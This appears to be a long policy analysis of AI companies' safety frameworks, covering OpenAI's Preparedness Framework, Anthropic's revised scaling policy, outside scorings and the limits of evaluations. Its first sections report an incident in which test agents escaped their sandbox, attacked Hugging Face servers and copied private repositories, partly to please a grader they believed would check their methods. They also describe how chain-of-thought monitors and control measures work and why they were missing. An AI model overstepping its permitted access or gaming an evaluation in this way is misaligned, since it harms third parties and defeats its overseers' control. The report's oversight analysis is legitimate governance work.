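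Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted. They had read online that a grader might also check how they found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, although this did not improve their scores. A few agents refused to join in and called the activity unethical.

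OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, because they would have hidden the abilities the test was meant to measure. Other protections were also missing, including the instructions OpenAI gives its products about staying within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer.

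The most important missing safeguard was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI already used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI tuned the monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about the incident. Still, the agents discussed their plans so openly in their reasoning that a much cruder monitor might have caught something.

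### A gap in scope or a failure to follow the policy?

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was in force at the time. OpenAI's August account of the incident does not discuss whether the framework required monitoring. When OpenAI first disclosed its involvement, it promised a review under the framework by its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. The later technical report mentions such a review, but that passage does not say whether OpenAI complied. Whether the framework required monitoring therefore has to be judged from its text.

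The framework covers deployments, and it is doubtful whether a test counts as one. OpenAI can also apply it to a model during development, but only if the company's forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This clause fails when the forecast is wrong, as OpenAI's was for this model. In unclear cases, OpenAI's own advisory group decides whether the framework applies.

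Many agents working for days on OpenAI's research systems arguably amount to a "large-scale internal deployment". GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, was already at the High level for cyberattacks, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by IT Brief New Zealand. On that reading, OpenAI owed safeguards against misalignment. But the framework lets the company rely on any one of several kinds of safeguard, such as monitoring or a sandbox, provided that safeguard deals with all the plausible dangers. OpenAI could have pointed to its sandbox, which it had tested.

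The framework makes the tests riskier in one respect. To measure a model's full ability, it calls for a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. This is good practice, because testing a model that keeps refusing reveals very little about what it can do. But the framework does not require extra monitoring to make up for the missing refusals, so a company following it closely would remove one layer of protection while asking the model to attack software.

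So the missing monitoring was mostly a gap in scope. OpenAI had already warned in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get past sandboxes and monitors and "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". But it did not connect this warning to the conditions under which staff would test such models.

The response to the early signs is harder to excuse this way. For High models, the framework requires round-the-clock staff who "detect, triage, and respond to security incidents rapidly", and limits access to what each job needs. Yet OpenAI had given many research workloads the same password for the package server. A team noticed forbidden internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not understand what the message board meant. In June, staff correctly identified the test causing trouble but let it run.

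These look like failures to carry out the policy, but a breach would be hard to prove. The staff did respond to the June alert, though badly, and the framework does not say when they must stop a test. The damage also fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm. That is some defence of the framework as a guard against the worst outcomes, but a poor one of it as a system for controlling models, because the same loss of control could do far more damage with a more capable model.

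### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced new monitoring rules on 18 August. OpenAI now requires monitoring during all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, if the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra is used with tools. These rules close the gap in the July tests.

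The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. OpenAI has also isolated its sandboxes more tightly and is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run.

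In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin both called this a rewrite. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

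OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the whole path from training to release. It calls for sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

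The automatic stop is probably more valuable than the fast off switch. A fast off switch would have made no difference in June, when staff could have stopped the test and chose not to. An automatic stop might have ended the episode on 26 May, if the monitors had detected the agents' first connection to the internet.

OpenAI has described these safeguards in blog posts and reports, but its framework still dates from April 2025. In that version, OpenAI said that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra with new protections, including stricter isolation for its internal development. Until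 the revised framework appears, OpenAI could relax its new monitoring rule without amending the current framework.

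## What will companies not commit to doing, even about the risks they cover?

A company can set a threshold for a risk, list the safeguards the risk calls for, and still not promise to stop if those safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic used to promise this, but in February 2026 it withdrew the promise and adopted rules that depend partly on what its competitors do. Other companies' commitments also depend partly on their rivals' behaviour, though in different ways.

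### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels to set out the safeguards that models of a given ability needed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The online discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes the company's slightly softer wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling gets ahead of safety.

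Anthropic deliberately left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood such models better. It also kept the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. Anthropic therefore always had a way out of the old commitments, but it had to rewrite its policy to use it.

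By early 2026, the promise was close to having a practical effect. One threshold in the old policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the promise.

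Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on.

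### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason is that society cares about the total risk from AI, which depends on every developer. If one company pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if that company had kept going. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

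Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic and two rivals each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If Anthropic pauses and its rivals carry on as before, the total falls from three points to two. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the rivals' combined risk from two points to more than three. So the argument requires rivals to become a good deal more dangerous without Anthropic in the race, not just to keep going.

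*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way a company's safety practices can spread to its competitors. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, which is some evidence of this kind of influence. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. If that effect is large, a pause by a leading company would slow its rivals as well, which would favor pausing over staying ahead.

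When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic added three practical difficulties:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that did not prove that the risk was high.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little headway at the US federal level.
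- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible".

The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because the old promise already required Anthropic to stop if it could not build the safeguards in time. But Anthropic no longer thought stopping alone would help. It does deserve some credit for rejecting an easier option, which was to keep the promise formally but define the levels it had left undefined so loosely that it could comply without much effort.

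### Plans, recommendations and goals

For each threshold, version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework lists what the company plans to do regardless of what others do, and what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic writes of the second group, its industry-wide recommendations, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ more for some dangers than for others. For known chemical and biological weapons, and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations continuously but doesn't guarantee it. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses, but doesn't say it expects them to be good enough. For automated research and development, it only "broadly" expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, which it could do without being safe if the rest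 of the industry is careless. Anthropic's commitments are therefore weaker at the thresholds where its own recommendations are most demanding.

Many of the plans come from a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls its targets public goals, not hard commitments. The company promises to grade its progress openly and to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier merely because it failed to reach it.

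One of these goals shows the system working well. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September.

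A goal this specific is more useful than a vague commitment because outsiders can see the deadline and the test. But if Anthropic had missed it, the only consequence would have been some embarrassment. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed not to proceed with the next model if safeguards were missing.

### Three situations in which competitors matter

Anthropic still promises to delay models in some circumstances. An appendix to version 3.4 describes three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

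| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that its risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
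| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The duty to wait when in the lead is the closest to the old promise, but it can end before the safeguards are ready. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to finish its safeguards. It has to wait, but after three months it may decide that its lead is no longer significant and carry on with the safeguards half built. The duty is most likely to end too early when the safeguards take longest, which is also the most dangerous case.

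The duty to keep up with careful competitors depends on knowing a lot about them. Companies keep much of their security secret, and poor evidence about a single competitor is enough to stop the duty from applying. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. It hopes that companies will publish clear demonstrations of their safety, partly so that commitments like these can work.

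### Several close rivals, one of them careless

Suppose Anthropic and two invented competitors, Birch and Cedar, are each about to finish a model that can automate AI research. Birch has excellent safeguards and has let outsiders check them, while Cedar has hardly any safeguards.

Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, so it has no duty to delay on that ground. One of its competitors, Cedar, lacks strong safety measures, so Anthropic also has no duty to match Birch's overall level of safety before it goes ahead. If Birch has a particular safeguard that is clearly better and cheap to copy, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not wait until it succeeds.

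This is the situation for which Anthropic designed the new policy, and nothing in the policy obliges it to stop. Several duties remain:

- It must keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.
- It must still publish a risk report every three to six months, acknowledge significant risks even if its rivals pose them too, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them.
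- If it relies partly on the argument that competitors would create much of the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.
- It must get a full outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions.

Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, which a company could do without a policy.

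Oddly, the behaviour of Cedar, the company least interested in safety, determines how much Anthropic has to do. If Cedar went bankrupt, Anthropic would have to meet Birch's standard or wait. The collective-action argument explains why Anthropic might not want to stop altogether while Cedar races ahead. It is a much weaker reason to excuse Anthropic from matching Birch, since Birch has shown that a company can have strong safeguards and remain competitive.

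### What Anthropic activated in November 2026

On the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing in November, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This part appears to be the threshold for automated research and development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold.

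There are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which must plausibly owe a lot to automated research and seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at twice the pace would bring a gain of about 81-fold.

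Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this, since for it to apply Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling. Acting early is sensible, because by the time a trend is visible in test results, the research behind it is already over. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but METR agreed that their catastrophic risks were low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

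Once Anthropic has met this threshold, its own plans apply. They look modest beside what it recommends for the industry:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Complete ambitious security research projects, and get better at finding jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants | Nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with the models |
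| Insiders | Keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour | Even malicious employees with the most access get no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
| The models' own goals | Assess the models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings | The models have no dangerous goals from training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

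Most of the plans list activities rather than the results that the recommendations call for. Anthropic could complete every security project on its list and still be unable to argue that its models are safe from theft by a powerful state.

Anthropic must also publish its progress on these plans in its risk reports and have at least one independent outside expert review it. Its last report came out in August, so the next might not appear until February 2027. A separate rule requires a full outside review of reports on individual models that have crossed the threshold. That rule is less clearly in force, because Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has crossed the threshold.

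Reaching the threshold does not in itself require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic would have to delay only if one of the situations in the appendix applied. The duty for a company in the lead could in principle apply already, because it covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, and that would be hard to find. OpenAI had announced in September that its Astra model was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Hacking is a different skill from AI research, but the announcement gives little reason to think that OpenAI is far behind.

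### How other companies respond to careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards but lets OpenAI loosen them if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

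Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, with no filters. OpenAI could argue that its own filters now prevent very little, because anyone they stop can download the other model, and it could then relax them somewhat. The rule against a meaningful increase in risk should prevent it from going much further, for example by releasing a model that is far more helpful than the rival's. Without that rule, the promise to stay more protective than the rival would constrain OpenAI very little, because the rival has no safeguards.

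The difference between the two policies matters most when nobody knows what a competitor is doing. If OpenAI cannot confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system, its safeguard requirements stay in place. Anthropic, however, has to match its rivals' care only if it finds strong evidence of that care, so without such evidence it is free to go ahead. OpenAI's rule is better on this point, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

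Google DeepMind's reasoning is much like Anthropic's, but its wording is broader. In its February 2025 framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other relevant organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify in that statement how many others must do so, how it would check, or whether it would tell anyone if it decided not to follow a protocol.

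Meta's old test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model cannot uniquely enable a catastrophe that a competitor's model already makes possible, so each dangerous release by a competitor could reduce Meta's duties, even without a clause about competitors. The current "substantially contribute" test mostly removes this problem.

xAI's framework of August 2025, which it has since replaced, contained a promise to shut a system down temporarily if running it would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. The word "unjustifiably" left xAI a lot of room. A company could cite the danger from its rivals as a justification, or the benefits of its product.

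### Who can decide, override and amend

Most of these rules depend on someone's judgement, so it matters who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) approve each risk report and make the final decision on any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

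If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that competitors pose anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. In the example with Birch and Cedar, this approval would probably be the most important check left. The Trust can also demand an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

The Trust has less power over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. So the board could abolish the Trust's right to block a risky decision even if the Trust objected. Anthropic must publish each new version and its changes by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give earlier notice. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can also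 overrule the Trust.

Anthropic has some checks on whether it follows its own rules. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and roughly once a year an outside party reviews whether the company followed the main procedures. Because this review focuses on procedure rather than "substantive outcomes", a reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a risk report without asking whether they should have signed it.

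At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release a model, and the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework follow the same process. Anthropic's board has more control over its company's framework, at least formally, because it has to approve an amendment before it takes effect, whereas OpenAI's board has to step in to stop one.

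The other three companies said less about this in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind required an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release. Meta let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI made designated "risk owners" responsible for dealing with identified risks. No outsider had a veto at any of the three, so each company could release a model with only the agreement of its own people, some of whom may have spent months building it.

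### The delay that Anthropic's policy did not require

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research is continuing. In late October, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's investor filing that the company would not slow down on its own.

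Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

Version 3.4, which was still in force two days later, does not appear to have required any of these measures. Amodei calls them "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time.

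The pause on releases is closer to the old promise than the training delay is, because the pause ends when the safeguards are better, though Anthropic still decides what counts as better. The training delay is planned to end in January, whether or not anyone can make a strong argument by then that the next model will be safe.

These steps also complicate the claim that one company cannot slow down alone, since Anthropic evidently can for a few weeks. It says it cannot promise an open-ended stop. Amodei wants the law to require a pause of 60 to 90 days after the training of each new frontier model, according to RBC's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026). That is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. The collective-action argument gives reason to expect this gap, since a pause puts a company at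 less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to pause too.

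## What do independent readings of the frameworks find that they guarantee?

Two groups of researchers have gone through safety frameworks clause by clause, and both found few firm commitments. One group scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The other sorted the clauses of OpenAI's framework by how much choice they leave to the people who apply them. Both groups read the versions current in 2025. OpenAI's is still in force, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have since replaced theirs.

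### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The larger study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It scores each framework on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 judgements. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what it does to reduce risk, and who is responsible.

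A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% on one it covers reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100% on one it covers fully. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". On how often a company retests its models, for example, Anthropic scored 100% because its policy set a schedule based on both elapsed time and growth in computing power, while OpenAI scored 0%.

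| Company | Overall score | Justifies what it leaves out | Promises to stop if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 25% |
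| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

The median overall score is 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could promise much more than most do. But 16 of the 65 best provisions come from outside the five leading developers. Ambitious promises may be easier to make for companies whose models are unlikely to test them.

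The frameworks are most precise about procedure and ordinary computer security. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to release a model. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses. But no company defines adequate safeguards against misuse in measurable terms, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

All twelve companies also scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, even though they could keep that promise regardless of what attackers do.

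### Reasons for leaving a harm out

Stelling and colleagues expected a framework to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. A company that left one of these out could still score well if it gave a strong reason backed by published research, its own openly described analysis of the threat, or named outside experts. No company scored above 50% on this criterion, and five scored zero.

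OpenAI's entry shows how the scorers reached their marks. They approved of its explanation for only studying nuclear weapons, because the explanation connects that decision to the obstacles to building one. They marked OpenAI down for saying that persuasion does not meet its criteria without saying which one it fails. They also thought the requirement that a risk be measurable might be too strict, and wanted OpenAI to cite research or outside experts.

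Amazon, by contrast, left out manipulation and loss of control and gave no reason. This is worse for readers than a poor reason, because they cannot tell whether Amazon considered these harms unlikely, dealt with them under another policy or never thought about them.

Anthropic scored 25%. The version of its framework that SaferAI assessed left out persuasion because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". The scorers objected that poor understanding is a reason to study a risk more closely, not to dismiss it.

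Google DeepMind's score of 10% is puzzling. Under the study's rules, a company has nothing to justify if it covers every listed risk and breaks loss of control into parts. Stelling and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with covering all the main domains and with at least some breakdown of loss of control. They may have found the breakdown not detailed enough, but the score would still seem too low.

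### How far to trust the scores

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a score of 34% does not mean Anthropic did a third of what a responsible company should. The scores also reflect whether a framework describes a process, not how good that process is. A company could earn marks for setting a threshold even if it were far too high to catch a dangerous model.

Small differences in rank mean very little. The criterion on exclusions makes up 5% of the total, so a score of 75% on it instead of 50% would have given OpenAI another 1.25 points, enough to close the gap with Anthropic. G42's third place also calls for some caution, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses.

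The averages can also hide important changes. The promise to stop when safeguards fall short counts for only about 3% of the total score, so if Anthropic's score on that criterion fell from 50% to zero after the February 2026 rewrite, its overall score would drop by only about 1.6 points.

A more serious weakness is that none of the study's 65 criteria covers how easily a company can rewrite its framework. Anthropic ranked first partly because of a promise that it dropped within three months of the study's publication.

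In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case for a model "will be updated" as staff learned more about the threats. In version 3.0, this became "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so they lowered the scores.

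Nobody seems to have scored the 2026 versions in the same way yet. The closest recent work is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares thresholds for cyberattacks, biology and automated AI research. It describes the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. It cites a 2026 document for Anthropic, so the problem seems to have remained after at least one rewrite.

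### Requests, demands and permissions

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method for analyzing affordances from the study of how people use objects. An affordance is something an object makes possible for a particular person. For example, a staircase gives most people a way to the next floor, but not someone in a wheelchair.

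The method grades how strongly an object steers people. A "wet paint" sign is a request because anyone can ignore it, while a ticket barrier is a demand because nobody gets through without a ticket. An object can also encourage, discourage, refuse or allow something a person already wants to do. Only demands and refusals leave people no way around them.

Coggins and colleagues applied these labels to OpenAI's framework from the positions of three decision-makers: the chief executive, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. The same provision can get different labels for different decision-makers.

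| Provision | Decision-maker | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership can decide without the advisory group | Chief executive | Allows bypassing risk evaluations |
| The same provision | Advisory group | Refuses attempts to block the decision |
| The board may reverse a decision | Board committee | Requests intervention when necessary |
| OpenAI drops the risk levels "low" and "medium" | Chief executive | Encourages release of models at the medium level |

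The last label is too strong, and "allows" would fit better. OpenAI explained that the two lower levels had played no part in how it applied the framework, and removing their names left the company as free as before to release models at those levels.

The study also compares the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories. Coggins and colleagues found that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three others. In the remaining 18, it merely allows evaluation. This count is a poor measure of how well OpenAI handles catastrophes, because the 18 include unfair discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental harm, which the framework was never meant to cover.

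### One clause, coded by hand

The study's main conclusion is that the framework contains no demands to reduce risk, and therefore guarantees nothing. A good test is a clause that the study's tables leave out. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough for that level. Coding the clause takes three steps:

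1. **Wording.** The clause is an instruction, with no "may" or "aim to". Judged by its wording alone, it is a demand.
2. **Decision-maker.** It binds OpenAI's leadership, which controls development and can act without the advisory group.
3. **Ways around it.** OpenAI itself specifies the standard, so it can end the halt by writing one. The board can object but does not have to.

In the method's terms, the clause is a request because there is a way around it. It still has value because OpenAI cannot satisfy it by doing nothing. Astra has reached the Critical level, but the framework still has no written standard for that level. Outsiders can cite the clause and ask OpenAI what the standard is, which they would have no grounds to do if the clause merely allowed a halt.

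Coggins and colleagues reach their conclusion partly by a different route. They argue that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and so cannot force anyone to do anything. By that reasoning, laws couldn't either, since a law is also only a text. The argument also conflicts with their own labels. They code the provision that keeps the advisory group from blocking the chief executive as a refusal, which in their method is just as strong as a demand. If the framework can contain a refusal despite being a PDF, it can also contain a demand for a safety test.

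The refusal works because the chief executive has real power over the advisory group, including the power to appoint its members. The study's better argument is that this power, together with the chief executive's control of the budget for carrying out the framework, leaves the board as the only check. Coggins and colleagues add that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but they cite only the 2024 announcement of its creation, which does not show who led it a year later.

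Outside enforcement could make some requests more like demands. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

The conclusion that the framework guarantees nothing is therefore right in a strict sense, because the framework does not prevent OpenAI from skipping a safeguard. But OpenAI has still made promises, and if it breaks them, others can hold that against the company.

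### From promises to practice

Both studies assess the text of the frameworks, which does not show what companies do. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public summary of test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Anthropic delayed training in November 2026 although its policy did not require it to. Scores based on the text would overrate xAI and underrate Anthropic.

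Rankings change when they include evidence from outside the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

An earlier set of promises gives some idea of how far AI companies can fall short of what they promise. In 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on testing, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them.

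The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, though it may have done so. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The scores could also be too generous, because all the evidence came from the companies.

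The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have published safety frameworks. Companies that write detailed policies may be better at carrying them out. But the six are mostly very large companies that publish a lot, which would raise their scores whatever they did in private.

Even a company that keeps its promises may not be safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that effective safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves, because companies adopt and apply them differently. It adds that the robustness of safeguards on models with published weights is still hard to evaluate, so their effectiveness against real attacks remains uncertain. OpenAI reported that its open models stayed below its High thresholds even after hostile retraining, though such retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

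Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores do not measure what companies do in practice. They reply that they chose practices that companies should document publicly, so a low score shows how little outsiders can hold the company to. This is a good answer when judging what a framework guarantees, because a company can drop a private practice without anyone outside noticing, even though that practice may protect the public very well.

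The answer is less convincing as a reason to score the framework alone, because outsiders can also hold a company to its other publications. A study limited to the framework would miss Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports, for example.

Outside audits could check directly what companies do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep, secure access to companies' non-public information, so that they can assess practices against relevant standards and verify companies' own claims about safety and security. Verifying those claims would still depend on how precisely a framework is worded. An auditor could have checked whether Anthropic retested its models on the schedule in its old policy, but even full access would not settle whether a company had acted "as appropriate".

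## What do evaluation and risk reports refuse to conclude?

A capability threshold only works if somebody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Companies and outside evaluators run tests to find out, but they decline to draw a surprising number of conclusions in their reports. Part of this caution comes from statistics, and the rest comes from weaknesses in the evidence and limits on what evaluators can see or publish.

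### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

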